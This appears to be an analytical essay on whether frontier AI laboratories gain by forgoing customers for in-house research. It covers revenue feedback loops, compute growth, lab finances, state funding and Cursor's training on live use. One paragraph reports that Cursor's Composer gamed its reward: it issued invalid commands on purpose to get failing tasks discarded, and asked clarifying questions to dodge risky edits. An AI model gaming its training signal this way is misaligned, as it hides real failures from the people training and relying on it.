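A laboratory that keeps its best models in-house gives up the revenue customers would have brought in. It also doesn't see how the models perform on customers' work, much of which its own staff would never think to test.

### How revenue feeds back into research

Cunningham and colleagues combine the research loop, in which AI helps to find better algorithms, with the loop in which revenue from better models pays for chips and data. With both loops running, progress keeps speeding up by itself if:

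research loop + training bought with new money + research bought with new money > 1

In symbols:

rc/(1 − a) + m(t + d) + mc(e + k)/(1 − a) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity.

| Letter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| a | effect of past discoveries on new ones |
| c | effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability |
| r | effect of capability on new discoveries |
| m | effect of capability on the money available |
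| t, d | effects of training compute and of data on capability |
| e, k | effects of experimental compute, and of compute for running AI researchers, on new discoveries |

The research loop is a rearranged form of the simpler feedback condition. New money can pay for training, meaning larger runs and more data, or for research, meaning experiments and AI researchers. Research spending improves the models only once it leads to better algorithms. The effects of both kinds of spending are multiplied by m, so they are zero if m is zero.

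The invented numbers from the simpler model were 0.5 for a, 2 for c and 0.2 for r. The research loop then contributes 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, and without customers growth slows down. Now suppose the laboratory has customers, and a 1 percent gain in capability brings in 0.1 percent more money. Suppose also that training compute helps models as much as better algorithms do, so t is 2, and that e and k add up to 0.5. Leaving data out, training contributes 0.1 × 2, or 0.2, and research contributes 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5, another 0.2. Adding these to the research loop's 0.8 gives 1.2, so with these numbers the customers are enough to make growth speed up.

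Someone other than customers could supply the money, but the payments would have to rise as the models improved. A patron who gave the laboratory $10 billion every year would pay for a lot of chips but leave m at zero. Investors could replace customers completely if they put in more money after each impressive model. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by counting fundraising as well as revenue.

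They haven't yet tried to fit the full condition to data, which would require estimates of five elasticities that aren't needed for the research loop. They also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop, which seems right because a laboratory has to sell a model, order chips and wait for a data centre before it benefits from the money.

### When a head start in chips runs out

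Suppose two laboratories own equally many chips, and one of them stops serving customers. This gives it 1.4 times its rival's research compute, about what OpenAI could have gained in 2024. The rival's chips grow 3.3-fold a year, which is how fast the world's total has been growing according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The research-first laboratory has less money, so its chips grow only 2.5-fold. Its lead in research compute is gone after *t* years, when:

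1.4 × 2.5^t = 3.3^t

t = ln 1.4 ÷ ln (3.3 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 1.2 years

The growth rate of 2.5 is only an illustration, because no laboratory of this size has given up its customers. The table shows how long the lead lasts at other growth rates, and for a laboratory that starts with twice its rival's research compute because it has moved the half of its chips that served customers to research.

| Yearly growth of the research-first laboratory's chips | Lead lasts, starting at 1.4 times | Lead lasts, starting at 2 times |
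|---|---|---|
| No growth | 3 months | 7 months |
| 1.5-fold | 5 months | 11 months |
| 2-fold | 8 months | 17 months |
| 2.5-fold | 15 months | 30 months |
| 3-fold | 42 months | 87 months |
| 3.3-fold | for good | for good |

How long the lead lasts depends heavily on how fast the laboratory adds chips. A laboratory that can triple its chips every year stays ahead for three and a half years, while one that can only double them falls behind within nine months.

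A research-first laboratory can lose its lead in research compute and still reach the goal first, because it has already run more experiments by the time the rival catches up. In the 2.5-fold case, the rival's total research compute since the start overtakes the laboratory's after about 22 months. The laboratory may well be first to a goal that is a year and a half away, but if the goal is five years away, the rival will by then have nearly three times as much research compute.

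Better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips, at least in training. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, the research-first laboratory needs it to grow about fourfold to offset its slower growth in chips, so its algorithmic progress must be 25 percent faster. An extra 40 percent of research compute would speed up that progress by roughly 18 to 40 percent at first, which might be enough. But because the rival adds chips faster, this advantage shrinks while the gap in chips grows. A laboratory therefore loses least by turning customers away shortly before it reaches its goal, provided it can predict when that will be.

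### Who pays the laboratories now

How much a laboratory's growth would suffer depends on how much of its spending customers cover. At Anthropic, that share has changed very quickly. The table uses revenue and operating losses from the company's stock-market filings, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Operating costs are the sum of the two.

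| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of it was not spending that investors had to cover. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to a change in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, and similar instruments. Accounting rules record a loss when those notes become more valuable, though the company spends no cash.

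Cunningham and colleagues write that laboratories finance their spending largely from outside investment rather than revenue. That was true of Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, but this year its customers have covered almost all of its running costs. To replace all customer revenue, investors would have had to contribute only about an eighth more in 2024, but now they would have to contribute an additional $17 billion a quarter.

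Much of this revenue comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more. Since most of the revenue depends on how much customers use the models, it could drop quickly if a competitor's models became better.

Anthropic's future bills are much larger than its present ones. It spent about $5 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, a rate of $20 billion a year. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due within twelve months. The $69.8 billion is three and a half times the current annual rate of spending and slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's level, so Anthropic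 is evidently counting on its revenue to keep growing.

OpenAI's finances are harder to follow because it has postponed its own stock-market listing until next year. It spent about $34 billion in 2025 and ended the year with annualized revenue of about $20 billion. Since revenue was lower earlier in the year, customers must have covered less than 60 percent of the spending. Investors then supplied $122 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). That is well over twice the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to computing this year.

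### Investors who pay for research

Investors can provide enormous sums. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November share offering and a private sale to companies including Nvidia and Google raised more than $107 billion. The founders sold some of those shares, so the company received about $105 billion before fees. That money and the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September give it roughly $237 billion.

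If Anthropic turned away all its customers and paid for its commitments with the proceeds of the largest share offering in history, the first year would cost $70 billion. If the bill tripled to $210 billion in the second year, the money would run out before that year ended, even without counting salaries. Less than two years of funding could be enough for a research-first frontier laboratory that was already close to its goal.

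Investors might have paid less for a company without customers. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told The Irish Times that asking whether OpenAI has the best model is "the wrong question". She values the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT and find it hard to switch. An investor who thinks this way would have little reason to finance a lab that planned to stop serving them.

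Investors can also change their minds. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares, down from the $2 trillion discussed in early October. The Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 percent between early October and the day the shares started trading. Revenue can fall too, but customers who run their business on a model don't usually abandon it because stocks fell.

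Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing services and about $114.5 billion on Google's over the next seven to ten years. Even if both companies invest the full amounts, their money will cover only about a third of this spending, and the rest has to come from customers or other investors.

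Anthropic's voting structure would make it easier than usual for the company to give up revenue. Its seven co-founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal notes that public shareholders can't outvote either. If the founders and the trust agreed to concentrate on research, other shareholders couldn't stop them but could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money again.

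Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest example of investors paying for research without a product. Ilya Sutskever founded the company after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist, and its plan was to build superintelligence without selling anything along the way. By November 2025 it had raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025). But Anthropic spends at least two-thirds of its computing budget on training, research and its own use of Claude. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, $3 billion would cover less than three months of that spending.

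SSI might not need as many chips. Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects 2026 to begin an age of research, in which progress depends on making models learn reliably from far fewer examples. If he is right, a small laboratory with better ideas could overtake a rich one. The main reason to doubt this is that the most important past discoveries gave much larger gains at large scale, so SSI might find the right idea and still need someone else's data centre to benefit fully from it.

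A laboratory that sells nothing also has to persuade investors that its models are improving. It can do this without releasing them, as OpenAI showed when it published mathematical results from a model that nobody outside the company could use. But such results are evidence only of mathematical ability, while $17 billion of quarterly revenue shows that many businesses find a model worth paying for. I would be surprised if private demonstrations raised that much from investors for long.

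### A state budget

A government could pay for research without expecting customers to pay it back. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines proposals to merge Western AGI development into one project. A merged project might be faster because it could pool all the chips. If five equally large laboratories joined, the project would have five times as many chips as each had alone, an increase equal to 16 months of growth at 3.3-fold a year. Each laboratory would have gained far less by turning away customers.

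This argument for speed depends on pooling, and a merged project could pool its chips and still keep its customers. Forethought expects it to sell less, because it would lack the very strong incentive that competition gives companies to offer better products to more people for less money. But a government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, which would bring in revenue and user feedback.

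Forethought also gives several reasons why a merged project could be slower. It would probably be more bureaucratic, and with fewer separate teams there might be less innovation. It could also provoke China into trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought doesn't know whether these effects would outweigh the extra chips. (It leans against a merger for a different reason, the concentration of power.)

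The cost would be a problem even for a rich country. According to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, American companies spend about $1 trillion a year on research and development, and public spending makes up about a quarter of the national total, so public research spending across all fields is roughly $330 billion. The $70 billion that Anthropic owes over the next year is about a fifth of that, and if the bill tripled, it would be nearly two-thirds.

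A state could pay such sums if its leaders thought the project was vital to national security. It might even increase funding with each more impressive model. Unlike a fixed annual budget, this would give the project the responsive funding that the feedback condition requires.

### What use teaches

Customers also provide experience that a company can use to train its models. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published unusually detailed accounts of how to do this. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next action, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

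Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns the model a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs it 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the programmer is more than 25 percent likely to accept it. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

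This method works only with suggestions made by the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to send the new version to users and watch what they do, which took one and a half to two hours in 2025. A laboratory without live users would need some other source of reactions to each new version.

The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes the product more pleasant to use but is very different from making the model better at programming.

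Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' interactions with the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it if it hasn't become worse. In one comparison, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often than the previous version's, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent.

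These are modest gains for so much data, though many small gains could add up. Cursor still does most of Composer's training in simulated programming environments, which can imitate a computer quite well but are much worse at imitating a user who gives vague instructions, changes the plan halfway through and then complains about the result. Live use is most valuable for teaching the model to work with such users.

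It also gives a model new ways to cheat. Cursor threw out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, since they notice when their work isn't getting done.

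Cursor's success as a model developer is only weak evidence for the value of live use. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an index of coding agents. But Cursor built it on Kimi 2.5, another company's freely available model, and trained it further on code and in simulated environments. Nobody has separated the contribution of users from that of the base model and the other training.

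Even Sutskever expects to need some deployment. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed how SSI's model would learn from being used. Marketing AI Institute quotes him saying that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release". He wants to build a model that would master new tasks quickly instead of knowing everything in advance, and such a model needs real jobs to learn from. However, a gradual release near the end of development could follow years of research without customers, so his remark doesn't support running a large chatbot business in the meantime.

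### Staff as demanding users

A research-first laboratory would still have users, because its own researchers would work with its models all day. They have the difficult, untidy problems that the laboratory most wants its models to solve, and they can usually explain what went wrong. Mark Chen argues that deployment speeds up OpenAI's feedback, but an AI researcher may learn more from a bug in a training run than from a million requests for holiday plans.

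In-house use can produce plenty of text. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. Even at $25 per million tokens, that buys nearly 100 million tokens, so a thousand such researchers would generate about 100 billion a day. This is at least comparable to the billions that Cursor collects in each five-hour cycle.

Human judgements would be much scarcer. If each of the thousand researchers judged 50 pieces of work a day, the laboratory would get 50,000 judgements a day, while Cursor's Tab model handles 8,000 times as many requests. Often 50,000 judgements would be enough to compare two versions of a model. If 70 percent of a model's edits normally survived, a laboratory would need about 13,000 edits from each version to reliably detect an improvement as small as Composer's. Training directly on such noisy feedback takes far more data, and Cursor needs large batches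 to make any progress.

The difference may matter less as agents take on longer tasks. Cursor's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours at a time and get clearer but less frequent feedback on a finished result. A researcher's verdict on a day-long experiment could be as informative as thousands of accepted or rejected lines of code. A small group of experts would be at less of a disadvantage if feedback came as fewer but more informative judgements.

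Researchers can't replace customers as a source of experience in every field. They will notice when a model misreads a graph of training results, but not when it mishandles a Belgian tax return. Losing that experience probably matters little if the goal is an AI that matches the best AI researchers. It would matter much more to a laboratory that wants AI to exceed people in all mental work, unless its models learned to generalise far better than today's.

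### Whether broad automation comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a more fundamental argument against concentrating on research. In a 2025 Epoch AI article, they claim that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of this, or roughly 20 percent, to research and development. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

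One percent more labour raises American output by about 0.6 percent, which they think is around five times the effect of one percent more research. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. A company that can automate either would therefore usually earn more by automating ordinary jobs, especially since much of the benefit of research goes to people who didn't pay for it.

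These figures are weak evidence about which laboratory will build the best AI first, because AI research could determine the pace of AI progress despite being a tiny part of the economy. In a separate discussion of AI research, Erdil and Barnett consider a runaway improvement in software about as likely as not if research needs only thinking. But they expect it to need experiments too, and they note that computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If thinking and experiments were no easier to substitute for each other in AI research, the runaway improvement would stop before efficiency had risen tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI, and manufacturing is a rather distant comparison.

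They also doubt that AI will automate research before other work. They list 14 tasks of a medical scientist and judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six, including one of the five most important. The others require laboratory work, coordination with colleagues, or long and complicated projects. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to do most other jobs.

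Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which needs no tissue samples and happens almost entirely on computers. Events since 2025 also only partly fit the argument. METR thinks AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably, even though AI has not automated most office jobs. But Anthropic's revenue also rose 14-fold in a year, so faster research and broad commercial use have arrived together.

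The argument is stronger for the later stages of automation. An AI that could run a research programme by itself would have to use many kinds of software, keep track of a project for months and work with people. Businesses would pay a great deal for those abilities. A laboratory that kept such a system in-house would give up far more revenue than one that withholds a coding assistant today, just when its AI researchers could use more chips than ever.
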